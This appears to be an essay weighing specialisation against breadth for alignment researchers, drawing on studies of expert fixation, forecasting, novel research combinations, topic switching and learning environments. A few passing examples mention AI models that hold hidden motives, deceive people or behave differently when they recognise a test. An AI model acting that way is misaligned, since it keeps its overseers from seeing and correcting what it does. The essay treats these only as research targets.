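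In a smaller study, two historians read documents about Abraham Lincoln's views on slavery. At first, the one who did not specialise in Lincoln explained away the contradictions much as trainee teachers did. He then began to suspect that the problem was his own ignorance of the nineteenth century, and read on with that in mind. His training had taught him to notice that he did not understand, but he still had to learn the subject, and it took considerable work to reach roughly the point where the Lincoln specialist had begun.

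Research on scientists supports the same conclusion. *General and Specific Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* reports that psychologists use many general skills when they design and interpret experiments, and that bright, motivated undergraduates lack many of these skills. In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) tried to separate such general skills from expertise in a particular research area.

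These studies mostly compare people with years of research experience to people with hardly any. They show that research experience carries over, but a generalist might have learned the same habits in the same time. Showing that depth teaches those habits better would require comparing equally experienced researchers, some who had stayed in one area and some who had worked in several.

What a specialist learns probably also depends on how they work. The National Research Council contrasts people who follow a fixed routine very well with *adaptive experts*, who can handle unfamiliar situations and keep questioning what they know. For example, some information systems designers accept a client's description of the problem and apply familiar techniques, while others treat it as a starting point and use the job to extend their skills. A specialist who keeps testing where a method fails is likely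 to be better prepared to switch to another.

### Fixation on familiar solutions

The main objection to specialising is that people who know one method well may stop noticing others. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*.

Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that people who have learned one solution can miss a simpler one. He used puzzles about measuring water with three jars, A, B and C. The first five could all be solved by filling B, then pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice. Luchins then introduced puzzles with a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, the long method gives 20 (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does filling A and pouring off C (23 − 3). *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of participants missed the shortcut. On a later puzzle that only the shortcut could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done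 the first five puzzles.

More practice can make the effect stronger. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice puzzles that needed the long method. Among students with no practice, 76% used the shortcut on both of the next two puzzles. After one practice puzzle 22% did, and after 40 only 7%. On the puzzle that required the shortcut, the success rate was 95% with no practice and 43% after 40 puzzles. The same practice that made students worse at noticing when they didn't need the long method also made them faster at it. Students who did 40 practice puzzles took about 18 seconds over the last one, against 32 seconds for students who did only one.

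Solving forty puzzles does not make someone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues tested strong chess players. They showed the players a position with a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three, and asked for the shortest way to win. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw almost the same position, with one piece moved so that the familiar mate no longer worked.

| Players | Found the shorter mate when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was blocked |
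|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 100% | Not needed |
| 6 international masters | 50% | 100% |
| 11 masters | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters | 0% | 100% |

The familiar mate reduced these experts to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, who would normally almost never beat them. Other experts badly underestimated the effect. Twelve who saw both solutions guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

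Eye tracking suggests why trying harder may not help. As Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet explain in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, players said they were looking for a shorter checkmate while their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar one. When the researchers later told players that the shorter checkmate had been there all along, one refused to believe it, saying "I would have noticed such a simple solution," according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*.

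### The specialist's reply

A specialist can answer that deeper expertise is the way to overcome fixation. The grandmasters noticed the familiar mate first, like everyone else, but all six went on to find the shorter one, typically within seconds. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that experts can be inflexible but become less so as their expertise grows.

*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports another limit to the effect. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert in the study avoided it. Fixation therefore seems most dangerous when a familiar method works well enough that nobody sees a need to look further.

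SAEs were in roughly that position in 2024, when they kept producing latents that people could interpret. Smith and colleagues' deep knowledge of SAEs did not stop them from testing the method against linear probes, but they ran the test only after their team had done work on SAEs that it later regretted.

The grandmasters' example also supports a broader kind of depth than expertise in one method. Their better solution was still within chess, which they had spent years learning as a whole. Someone who has only trained SAEs has not practised using linear probes, so the closer equivalent of a grandmaster is a researcher who knows interpretability deeply, including several of its tools.

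Losing a method may be more like a change in the rules. Bilalić and colleagues describe an experiment in which bridge players faced a computer under altered rules, and experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes. Bilalić and colleagues do not count this as evidence that experts are inflexible, because the altered game was new and nobody was yet an expert in it. But a researcher whose method has just fallen out of favour is in much the same situation. That researcher can still take some comfort from the experiment, because the bridge experts kept beating the novices under the new rules.

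## The case for broad knowledge

If long practice with one method can stop researchers noticing a better one, an obvious remedy is to learn several. Supporters of breadth can offer three arguments. First, someone who knows several methods loses less when one fails. Second, breadth helps people find new ideas, many of which combine areas that specialists keep apart. Third, someone who knows the alternatives can tell sooner that an approach isn't working.

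### Epstein's argument in *Range*

The journalist David Epstein made a popular version of this case in *Range: Why Generalists Triumph in a Specialized World* (2019), and he explains its main ideas in Next Big Idea Club's interview *Why Being a Jack of All Trades Beats Being a Master of One*. He starts from the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between "kind" problems, where feedback is accurate and next year's work resembles this year's, and "wicked" problems, where people can't rely on either. He thinks specialising suits kind problems and that people with broad experience tend to do better on wicked ones, especially when everyone around them is becoming more specialised.

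One reason Epstein gives is that people with broad knowledge can carry ideas between fields. Dedre Gentner, a researcher at Northwestern University, tested how well students could recognise the underlying structure of problems from different disciplines. A reasonable number could do it in their own subject, but very few could do it elsewhere. The exceptions were students on an integrated science programme, who had no main subject and had learned how several sciences approach problems. People told Epstein that these students were falling behind because they had not specialised. The programme may have attracted unusually able students, though, so their results don't show that breadth alone made the difference.

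Epstein does not think everyone should be a generalist. He describes research on inventors in which specialists and generalists made different kinds of useful contributions, while people who were neither very broad nor very deep contributed little. The largest contributions came from "polymaths", who usually began with depth in one area and later gave up some further depth to gain breadth. Most of the generalists in his book had not set out to be broad. They kept looking for work that fitted their abilities and interests, and picked up a wide range of skills on the way. An alignment researcher following their example would change methods after learning something about the work or about themselves, rather than deciding at the start to learn six methods.

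### Breadth as insurance

To illustrate what breadth can insure against, suppose each method has a 40% chance of falling out of use within five years. A specialist puts all their effort into one method, and a generalist divides the same effort equally between three.

| | Specialist | Generalist whose methods fail independently | Generalist whose methods can fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of method-specific skill lost | 40% | 40% | 40% |
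| Chance of losing all of it | 40% | 6% | 21% |
| Chance of losing none of it | 60% | 22% | 34% |

The last column assumes a 20% chance of one event that ends all three methods. If that event doesn't happen, each method has a 25% chance of failing independently, which keeps the overall risk for each at 40%.

Breadth makes a total loss less likely but some loss more likely, without reducing the average loss in any of these cases. That is a good trade for someone who could not afford a year without work. It matters less to the field, which can spread its risk by having different specialists work on different methods.

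The protection also depends heavily on which methods the generalist knows. SAEs, linear probes and cross-layer transcoders all read a model's internal activity, so an employer who lost interest in interpretability would have less use for all three. Marks similarly suggested that some of the bad news about SAEs should count against interpretability as a whole. Someone who knew SAEs, RLHF and behavioural testing would be safer, because the three have different weaknesses, but they would take longer to learn because they have less in common.

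Breadth can shorten the time it takes to learn a new method when it replaces the ones a researcher knows, which may happen even if those were well chosen. Natural language autoencoders did not exist in 2024, but a researcher who already knew both SAEs and reinforcement learning would have understood much of how they worked.

A surviving skill also has to be good enough to use. If employers want the best person in a method, a generalist with a third of a specialist's experience may keep a skill that doesn't get them hired. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found a citation advantage for specialised biomedical researchers, which suggests that this disadvantage is real, at least early in a career.

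As evidence, Epstein cites research across a dozen countries in which people whose education prepared them for a particular career earned more at first, but adapted less well as work changed and were worse off in the long run. This fits the insurance argument, but general education mostly teaches skills that stay useful in many jobs, such as mathematics and writing, rather than several narrow methods. An alignment researcher could get similar protection by learning statistics and experimental design thoroughly while using only one or two methods.

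### Combining distant ideas

The best-known evidence that unusual combinations of knowledge benefit research comes from *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013). The study examined 17.9 million research articles from all scientific fields, using the journals each article cited as a sign of the knowledge it drew on.

For every pair of journals, they counted how often articles published in a given year cited both. They then shuffled the citations by computer, keeping the number and timing of each paper's citations the same, to find out how often the pair would occur by chance. This gave each pair a score:

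z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) ÷ (standard deviation of the shuffled counts)

A positive score means scientists cite the two journals together more often than chance would predict, and a negative score means less often. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia*, but −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

Uzzi and colleagues summarised each article with two numbers. The first was the median score of its journal pairs, which measured how conventional the article was overall. They called an article highly conventional if its median was in the top half of all articles. The second was the score at the 10th percentile, near the unusual end of the list, which showed whether the article also contained some rare combinations. If this score was below zero, they counted the article as having novel combinations. They then checked which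 articles were among the 5% most cited after eight years.

| Overall character of the article's sources | With some novel combinations | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11% became hits | 5.82% |
| Less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Articles with a conventional base and a few unusual combinations were nearly twice as likely as the average article to become hits. The pattern held across decades and in analyses of 243 separate fields. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) reproduced the link between these combinations and citations using almost 38 million papers from another database.

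This is good evidence for a little novelty, but weaker evidence for being broad in everything. Articles with unusual combinations and a less conventional base did slightly worse than conventional articles with no novelty at all. Articles with a median score between the 85th and 95th percentiles succeeded most often. Uzzi and colleagues suggest that new ideas are easier to absorb in a familiar setting, and point out that Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry even though calculus had helped him find them.

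A team can also produce novel combinations without any one member being broad. Articles by three or more authors contained novel combinations 49.7% of the time, against 36.1% for single authors, and were just as conventional overall. Benjamin Jones, who had argued that growing knowledge forces people to specialise, co-wrote the study, and he and his colleagues think teams help scientists cope with that problem. But someone still has to notice that two specialists' ideas fit together. Risha and colleagues found that interdisciplinary teams of generalists were more likely than teams of specialists to produce disruptive papers, which suggests that broad individuals may be useful inside teams too.

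Natural language autoencoders are a plausible example of broad knowledge helping alignment research, since they combine the basic design of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with reinforcement learning. The paper that introduced them had several authors, so its success doesn't show whether one person needed to know both areas well.

### What the citation studies can miss

The pairs of journals a paper cites are a rough guide to where its ideas come from. *Co-citations in context* (2019) criticises this method for taking too little account of differences between disciplines, and describes an earlier study in which three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4% of unusual combinations. A paper could seem to combine ideas in an unusual way partly because it cited one of those journals.

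*Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) compared a revised version of Uzzi and colleagues' novelty measure with experts' opinions of biomedical papers. When a paper's novelty score was one standard deviation higher, experts labelled it a "new finding" about 7% more often. The measure is therefore related to experts' judgments, but only modestly. Bornmann and colleagues also describe interviews in their own field with researchers who had written landmark papers. These researchers said their ideas had come from practical problems, conversations with colleagues and contact with other disciplines, and the papers they cited mainly placed those ideas in context.

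The measure would also miss many of the combinations that matter to an alignment researcher. Papers on RLHF and SAEs often appear in the same venues, so a paper combining the two could look conventional. Uzzi and colleagues' results are more relevant to someone bringing psychology or economics into alignment than to someone learning a second machine learning method.

Unusual work is also risky. Ke and colleagues review research on patents, which found that novel combinations had less impact on average but more variable results, so they produced more failures and some large successes. Other studies they discuss found that reviewers gave novel grant proposals lower ratings, and that novel papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals and took longer to gain recognition. That recognition may come too late to help a researcher who needs a new job within two years.

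Citations may also undervalue some kinds of novelty. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) classified 15,322 articles in *Nature Communications* and reports that articles with new results tended to receive more citations than articles that also offered new theory and methods. The pace of a field may matter too. Among the mathematicians described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Creating, Fast and Slow*, generalists did relatively better where change was slower.

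### Knowing when a method is failing

Epstein's examples from medicine show that being good at something is different from knowing when to do it. He says that specialised surgeons have fewer complications, even after researchers control for how often each surgeon has performed the operation, but that they are also far more likely to operate when the patient doesn't need it. An alignment specialist could similarly train excellent SAEs for a task that a linear probe would do better.

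Epstein also cites a finding that patients with certain heart conditions are less likely to die if they enter a teaching hospital during a national cardiology convention, when many leading specialists are away. He thinks this is because they undergo fewer of the procedures that specialists keep performing after evidence has shown the procedures don't work. The doctors who stay behind may well be cardiologists too, so the finding is better evidence about the habits of leading specialists than about generalists.

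The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested judgement more directly in his research on political forecasting. Over almost 20 years he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had to say how likely each of three outcomes was, for example that a government would lose power, keep it or strengthen its position. Tetlock checked whether events they considered 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, and whether they gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what didn't. On average, the experts barely beat someone who gave all three outcomes an equal chance.

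Better forecasters differed from worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock called the two styles "fox" and "hedgehog", terms he borrowed from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that hedgehogs preferred to apply one analytical tool to many subjects and were unusually confident. Foxes used many tools, gathered information from varied sources and were more willing to say "maybe".

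*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post about Tetlock's book, reports that foxes averaged 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025 on a scale where random guessing scored −0.01. The best foxes' predictions explained about 20% of the variation in what happened, and the worst hedgehogs' predictions explained less than 7%. The foxes' lead was real but small compared with that of the best statistical models, which explained 47%.

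Foxes were also better at changing their minds. Tetlock calculated how far an unexpected result should have moved each expert's beliefs, given their earlier predictions. Foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. Suppose an interpretability researcher is 70% confident in SAEs, and a disappointing test should reduce this to 40%. A researcher who updated like the foxes would end at about 52%, and one who updated like the hedgehogs at about 64%.

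### Do foxes have broad knowledge?

Tetlock measured a style of thinking, not experience in several fields. A researcher who has spent a decade on one problem can still use several methods on it and doubt all of them. Foxes made better predictions inside their own field than outside it, so expertise seems to have helped them. Hedgehogs did worse inside their own field, perhaps because knowing more helped them defend their theory.

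Too much openness can also hurt. When Tetlock asked experts to consider a range of possible futures before predicting, the foxes became less accurate because they took unlikely possibilities too seriously. A researcher who knows several alignment methods could similarly keep finding reasons to try another one.

A later forecasting tournament also weakened the evidence for foxes. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 questions over two years. Whether people rated themselves as more like a fox or a hedgehog did not significantly predict their accuracy. A separate test of open-mindedness did, but its correlation with accuracy was only 0.10, compared with about 0.2 for political knowledge. The fox question was a single self-rating and may have been too crude to detect a difference,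 but these results make it harder to treat thinking style as the main source of good judgement.

### Predicting events and doing research

Forecasters and researchers also succeed in different ways. Tetlock's scoring counted every prediction, so a few brilliant ones could not make up for many confident mistakes. In research, one important success can outweigh many failures, and Ngo told newcomers to alignment to expect this. That may favour hedgehogs. Gardner and Tetlock accept that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the correct predictions about surprising events, but also raise many false alarms. In his 2007 talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock gave the civil war in Yugoslavia and the collapse of the internet bubble as examples of events that hedgehogs predicted correctly. They also wrongly predicted a global depression and that the Dow Jones share index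 would reach 36,000.

The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs on different grounds in a reply to Gardner and Tetlock. He argued that economists mostly try to predict what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy, and that a few simple principles help more with this than a mixture of many approaches. His example was Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. Gardner and Tetlock doubted that hedgehogs would do better on such questions but thought the idea worth testing. This is hard to test in politics, because governments rarely adopt the exact policy a forecaster had in mind. Alignment researchers can often create the conditions themselves, for example by training a model in a certain way and checking whether it still deceives people.

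Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in an interview about *Expert Political Judgment*, that political experts are good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and setting out options. These abilities matter in research too, so poor forecasting doesn't show that someone is a poor researcher.

Researchers do have to forecast when they decide whether to stay with a method. Someone who spends another year on SAEs is betting that the work will be useful, and Tetlock's findings are most relevant to that decision. A specialist could ask colleagues who use other methods for help with it. In the later tournament, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to teams that shared information and challenged one another's reasoning. Working in a team had a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy, three times the correlation for open-mindedness.

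## The case for one deep skill plus breadth, and for changing specialism on purpose

A researcher may want a specialist's depth and some of the protection that breadth gives. The T-shaped profile and successive specialisation are both meant to offer this, and people often confuse them. The main difference is that a T-shaped researcher keeps up breadth alongside one deep skill, while a successive specialist goes deep in one area after another.

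### How each profile uses time

A T-shaped researcher who gives one day of each working week to side areas will have spent a full working year on them after five years, or about four months on each of three areas. A successive specialist can spend that year on the main area instead, but loses a block of months to relearning after each move.

Whether the T-shaped researcher or the successive specialist spends less time on learning new methods depends partly on how long methods last. A day a week on rival methods is a lot of time to spend preparing for a change if the current method stays useful for ten years. If it lasts two, a successive specialist may spend much of a career as a beginner. The T-shaped researcher has also done the extra learning in advance, whereas the successive specialist may need months to retrain just as funding for the old work runs out.

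The two profiles can support each other, because working in side areas helps a researcher see where to specialise next and meet people who work there. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues found in *Collaboration and topic switches in science* (2024) that a scholar's chance of starting on a new topic rises with the number of earlier collaborators. But just after a move, the researcher needs all their spare time for the new area and neglects the old side areas.

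Becoming expert enough in two fields to combine them seems to take years. According to *Taking census of physics* (2019), physicists who published in interdisciplinary physics first did so six to seven years into their careers on average, roughly double the time for moves into nuclear or condensed matter physics. Most had started in another subfield.

### Evidence on T-shaped researchers

Most support for T-shaped profiles is managerial opinion. Wladawsky-Berger (2015), who blogs about innovation, noted that more and more articles praised T-shaped professionals, and quoted Tim Brown's description of such people. These articles show that managers like the idea, but rarely compare T-shaped people with anyone else.

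The closest direct test is a study of inventors at the manufacturer 3M. *Balancing breadth and depth of expertise for innovation* (Boh, Evaristo and Ouderkirk, 2014) found that inventors with broad expertise produced more inventions, while those with deep expertise produced more technically influential ones. Inventors needed both breadth and depth to build a strong record of turning inventions into products that sold. The nearest equivalent in alignment may be getting a safety technique into a company's training or monitoring, which requires knowing how other teams work. For someone who only wants to improve the technique, the 3M results favour depth.

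Other research concerns only the breadth part of a T-shape. In *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, Nagle and Teodoridis (2020) studied what happened when researchers unexpectedly began using Microsoft's Kinect, a motion-sensing device, in their work. They found that diversified researchers were more likely than equally able specialists to build impactful work on knowledge from outside their own areas. Critics often say diversified researchers lack depth, so this result supports breadth but doesn't show that a T-shape is better than being a generalist.

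Working on other topics need not make a researcher's main expertise shallower. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, separates specialisation, the share of someone's work on a topic, from experience, the amount of work they have done on it. A postdoc whose five papers are all about heart transplants is more specialised than a professor with 25 papers on heart transplants and 25 on other things, but the professor has more experience. Across nearly a million biomedical papers, a team's experience in a paper's topic predicted high citations much better than its specialisation did.

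If this holds for individuals too, the main drawback of side work is delay. A T-shaped researcher who spends four days a week on the main area needs three years and nine months to gain three years' full-time experience in it.

Two studies offer some evidence about when to broaden. *The differential impact of knowledge depth and knowledge breadth on creativity* (Mannucci and Yong, 2018) found that in Hollywood animation, depth helped creativity more early in a career and breadth helped more later. But leaving all the breadth until later is a disadvantage for people who want to manage. *Dynamic Demands Versus Durable Skills* (Chattopadhyay, Won and Bidwell, 2026) matched patents to LinkedIn profiles and found that pharmaceutical scientists with narrower experience were promoted faster while they were scientists, but those with broader experience advanced faster once they became managers. The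 specialists broadened their work after moving into management, but their earlier narrowness still slowed their advancement.

### What happens before a hot streak

A *hot streak* is a run of work with much more impact than the person's usual work. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) examined what 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists worked on before and during hot streaks. The study measured impact by auction prices, IMDb film ratings, and citations over ten years.

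For scientists, they grouped each person's papers into topics according to which papers shared references. They then measured how varied the work was in a given period:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₘ log pₘ) ÷ log n

Here n is the number of papers, m is the number of topics, and each p is the share of papers on one topic. H is 0 if every paper is on the same topic and 1 if every paper is on a different one. Ten papers spread evenly over five topics score 0.70. If eight are on one topic and two on another, they score 0.22.

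Liu and colleagues compared each person's real hot streak with one given a random start date, to see what chance would produce. People's work was more varied before their real streaks, and more concentrated during them, than chance would predict. The variety of the chemist John Fenn's work fell from 0.55 to 0.25 when he began to concentrate on electrospray ionisation, which won him a Nobel Prize in 2002.

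The order mattered. When scientists explored and then concentrated, their chance of starting a hot streak was 19.2% above the baseline, compared with 20.5% for artists and 13.8% for directors. These increases are relative, so a baseline chance of 10% would become about 12% for scientists. Exploring without concentrating afterwards was associated with a lower chance than the baseline, as was concentrating without exploring first. Liu and colleagues describe the overall effect as modest.

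The order may not have caused the success. A scientist who stumbles on a promising result will probably drop other projects to pursue it, in which case the discovery explains both the focus and the hot streak. Someone who followed the same order without making a discovery might gain nothing. Scientists also tended to work in smaller teams before a streak and larger ones during it, so new collaborators or money could have contributed. The sample includes only people whose careers lasted long enough to analyse, so it probably leaves out anyone who explored for three years and then ran out of funding.

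If the pattern is causal, it supports changing specialism more than spending one day a week on breadth, because the scientists explored and concentrated in separate periods. Those who had two hot streaks explored and then concentrated both times. The topic they settled on was also less likely to be the most popular, most cited or most recent of those they had explored, which is a reason for a newcomer who plans to try several alignment methods to hesitate before picking the most fashionable one.

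### Frequent switching is different from a deliberate move

Research on topic switching can look like a warning against specialising in one topic after another. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) analysed 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the American Physical Society's journals, and measured how often two consecutive papers by the same person were on different topics. Most of the physicists had three or four main topics.

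The 10% of physicists with the most citations per paper switched topics less than average at every career stage. The most productive 10% switched less than average for roughly the first 12 years, but more after that. Zeng and colleagues suggest that funders should help young scientists focus their research. They also offer another explanation for the early pattern: people may switch often because their topic is dull or too hard to make progress on.

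However, this measure mostly picks up people who alternate. Imagine three researchers with different habits:

| Publishing pattern | Consecutive papers on different topics |
|---|---|
| Ten papers on one topic, ten on a second, ten on a third | 7% |
| Four papers on a main topic, then one on a side topic, repeated | about 40% |
| Two topics, always alternating | 100% |

The successive specialist in the first row would count as very stable. The T-shaped researcher in the second row would count as unstable if they published on their side areas, but not if they only learned about them. Zeng and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against working on several topics at once than against changing topics every few years.

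Other studies come closer to testing deliberate moves. In *Understanding and modeling diverse scientific careers of researchers* (2015), Chakraborty, Tammana and colleagues found that most prominent computer scientists worked on very diverse fields over their careers, but on only one or two at a time. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found that the same combination was associated with more citations for biomedical researchers. Papers received about 4% more citations when the similarity between a researcher's topics in consecutive three-year periods was 0.1 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The team does not treat this as causal, since it may reflect a talent for spotting promising topics.

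Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* describes an analysis of more than 14,000 authors. Physicists who entered a new field and stayed there tended to write more highly cited papers than before. Similarly, *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that among about 5,000 academics who started a new research agenda after getting tenure, papers on the new agenda had more impact than papers continuing the old one. Both comparisons leave out people whose attempt to move failed. Someone living on a one-year alignment grant also cannot take the same risk as an academic with tenure.

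The largest study in this group suggests why moving might help. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, examined 3 million scientists and modelled how the number of fields each one had published in (F) grew with their number of papers (N):

F ∝ N^β

A higher β means that someone keeps entering new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics and computer science, had a β of 0.72, so when his number of papers doubled, his number of fields grew by about 65%. For a specialist physicist with a β of 0.23, the number of fields grew by only 17%.

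Among scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the quarter with the highest β were more likely than the lowest quarter to write highly disruptive papers throughout their careers. Late in their careers, the high-β scientists were about as disruptive as young specialists. But they published substantially fewer papers a year, which could hurt them when applying for jobs.

Papers that cited more fields were less likely to be disruptive, so drawing on many fields at once does not explain the advantage. Lin and colleagues think that entering a new field loosens a scientist's attachment to the ideas they trained on. That would favour changing fields over maintaining broad knowledge of many, but a scientist with a high β could have specialised in one field after another or never stayed in one long enough to go deep.

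### Keeping the problem and changing the method

Changing specialism can be a small move. According to Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science*, few scientists leave their original focus, and those who do tend to move gradually and bring favourite topics with them. An alignment researcher can make a gradual move by staying with a problem while changing the methods they use on it.

Machine learning offers a partial precedent. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in the decade before deep learning took over. They compared the text of each researcher's new and old papers and scored their similarity out of 100. From 2013, a similarity score 10 points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but a citation ranking about 1.8 percentile points lower.

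On this measure, someone who applied deep learning to a problem they had always studied would count as having moved. Some of the people who benefited from moving may therefore have kept working on the same problem, though the results don't show how many. Those who moved furthest may also have had skills that happened to suit deep learning.

For example, suppose an alignment researcher specialises in finding out whether a model has a hidden motive. Their deep skill is knowing how to build a test model with a known motive, what false alarms look like, and how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In 2024 they might have used SAEs, and in 2026 they might use natural language autoencoders. For breadth, they could learn about RLHF, because a flawed reward can create hidden motives, and behavioural testing, because it works without access to activations. When SAEs lose favour,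 this researcher has to learn a new tool but still knows what a convincing result would look like.

*How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends that newcomers survey the research agendas and work out which problems they want to solve before choosing skills, because the problem determines which skills they need.

The deep skill can also come from outside alignment. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* is by a researcher who took a doctorate in combinatorics, worked as a software engineer at start-ups for a couple of years, and now leads research on language models at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation. The careers charity 80,000 Hours says in its guide *AI safety technical research* that strong software engineers can apply to contribute to empirical research even without a background in machine learning. It suggests theoretical work for people with a very strong background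 in mathematics or theoretical computer science. None of these skills depends on a particular alignment method staying popular.

### A version of the advice that could be wrong

The advice to be "T-shaped", with one deep skill plus breadth, can be too vague to test. *The Research Space* (2016) looked at 215,390 scholars with Google Scholar profiles and at least ten cited papers, and found that 99.2% had published in three or more of 308 fields, mostly closely related ones. On a loose definition, nearly all of them are T-shaped. If a T-shaped researcher's career goes badly, an adviser can also always say that the researcher lacked breadth.

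More precise measures exist. Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2018), in *Specialization vs diversification in research activities*, separate the extent, intensity and relatedness of a scientist's diversification. These correspond roughly to how many side areas someone has, how much they work on them, and how close they are to the main one. For alignment, a testable version also has to say which layer the depth is in:

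| Part of the advice | Testable version |
|---|---|
| How deep | At least three years' full-time experience, including leading a project whose results other specialists have used |
| Which layer | A problem, a discipline or a general research skill, so that the depth does not rely on one tool or method |
| How many side areas | Two or three, at least one of which would stay useful if the researcher's main method failed |
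| How well | Able to run a standard experiment in each side area unaided and notice when it has gone wrong |
| How much time | About one day a week |

No study has established these thresholds, so anyone testing the advice should try others too. If the advice is right, when a widely used method loses favour, T-shaped researchers will be doing good work with another method within a year more often than specialists or generalists with the same total experience. Before the method declines, their work in their main area should also be nearly as good as the specialists'. Reviewers who don't know the researchers' histories could judge the work.

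The advice would fail if specialists in the same problem adapted as quickly as T-shaped researchers, because the weekly day of breadth would have brought no benefit. It would also fail if generalists adapted as quickly and did equally good work, since depth would have been unnecessary. Whoever runs the test must classify people before the method declines, because it would be too easy to decide afterwards that the researchers who coped well had been T-shaped.

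Successive specialisation needs a different test. If mastering one specialism teaches people how to master another, each new one should take less time than the last, even after allowing for how closely related they are. A researcher who takes three years to become expert in one area and another three in a similar one has gained a second specialism but has not become any faster at learning a new one.

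## Whether alignment research gives feedback people can learn from

Specialists and generalists both rely on learning from experience, and how much they learn depends largely on the feedback they get. A specialist's fifth year on a method is worth more than the first only if the earlier years taught them something true. Alignment research gives good feedback on some tasks and almost none on others. Epstein treats poor feedback as a reason to be broad, but the research he draws on is about a slightly different question.

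### Kind and wicked learning environments

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a story from the medical author Lewis Thomas about a physician at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was known for recognising typhoid early. The physician believed that the disease showed in the tongue, so he felt each patient's tongue before predicting typhoid. His predictions were always right because he was carrying typhoid from patient to patient on his hands.

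The physician got plenty of feedback, but his own actions had produced the outcomes he took as evidence. Robin Hogarth used the story in 2001 to introduce *wicked* learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* environment, accurate and plentiful feedback links outcomes to the appropriate judgements or actions. People need a kind environment to develop accurate intuitions, since practice in a wicked one may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

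An alignment research team that believes in a method will probably give it the best engineers and the most computing power. If the method then produces the team's best results, the team may conclude that its belief was right, even though another method might have done as well with the same support.

### Where people learn and where they apply it

Hogarth and colleagues made the distinction more precise by separating the setting where people learn something (L) from the target setting where they use it (T). In their example, a personnel manager has seen how well a test predicted past employees' performance and now uses it to choose between candidates. The manager's judgement will be reliable only if the information in L matches the information in T. The last column below adds examples from alignment.

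| Case | How L and T match | Personnel manager | Alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They are the same | Test scores predict performance perfectly | Predicts whether a program that always crashes on one input will crash on it again |
| B | They differ only by chance | Scores predict performance imperfectly | Predicts which of two settings will train a better model, when results vary a little between runs |
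| C | L lacks part of T | The company never hired low scorers, so the manager has not seen how they perform | Has read about projects that worked, but not about most of those that failed |
| D | L includes things that are no longer in T | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager hasn't noticed | Learned to catch models that told both obvious and subtle lies, but new models tell only subtle ones |
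| E | They overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | The people hired had excellent mentors, which improved their performance | Judges a method by projects that had the best engineers |
| F | They have nothing in common | Chooses by appearance, which has nothing to do with performance | Judges a method by how polished its demonstrations look, when polish has nothing to do with whether it works |

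Cases A and B are kind environments and the other four are wicked. Someone in a kind environment may still predict worse than someone in a wicked one if the results are very noisy. More data reduces random error but may not correct a systematic mismatch. A researcher can deal with a noisy result by repeating the experiment, but a hundred tests on small models may not show how a method behaves on a large one.

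When failures go unpublished, researchers can badly overestimate how often a method works. Suppose 100 teams try a method and 20 succeed. If 18 of the successful teams publish their results and only 12 of the other 80 do, a newcomer who reads all 30 papers will see a success rate of 60%, three times the true rate. Hogarth and colleagues describe the same *survivorship bias* in business, where people overestimate a new company's chances because they don't see the entrepreneurs who failed.

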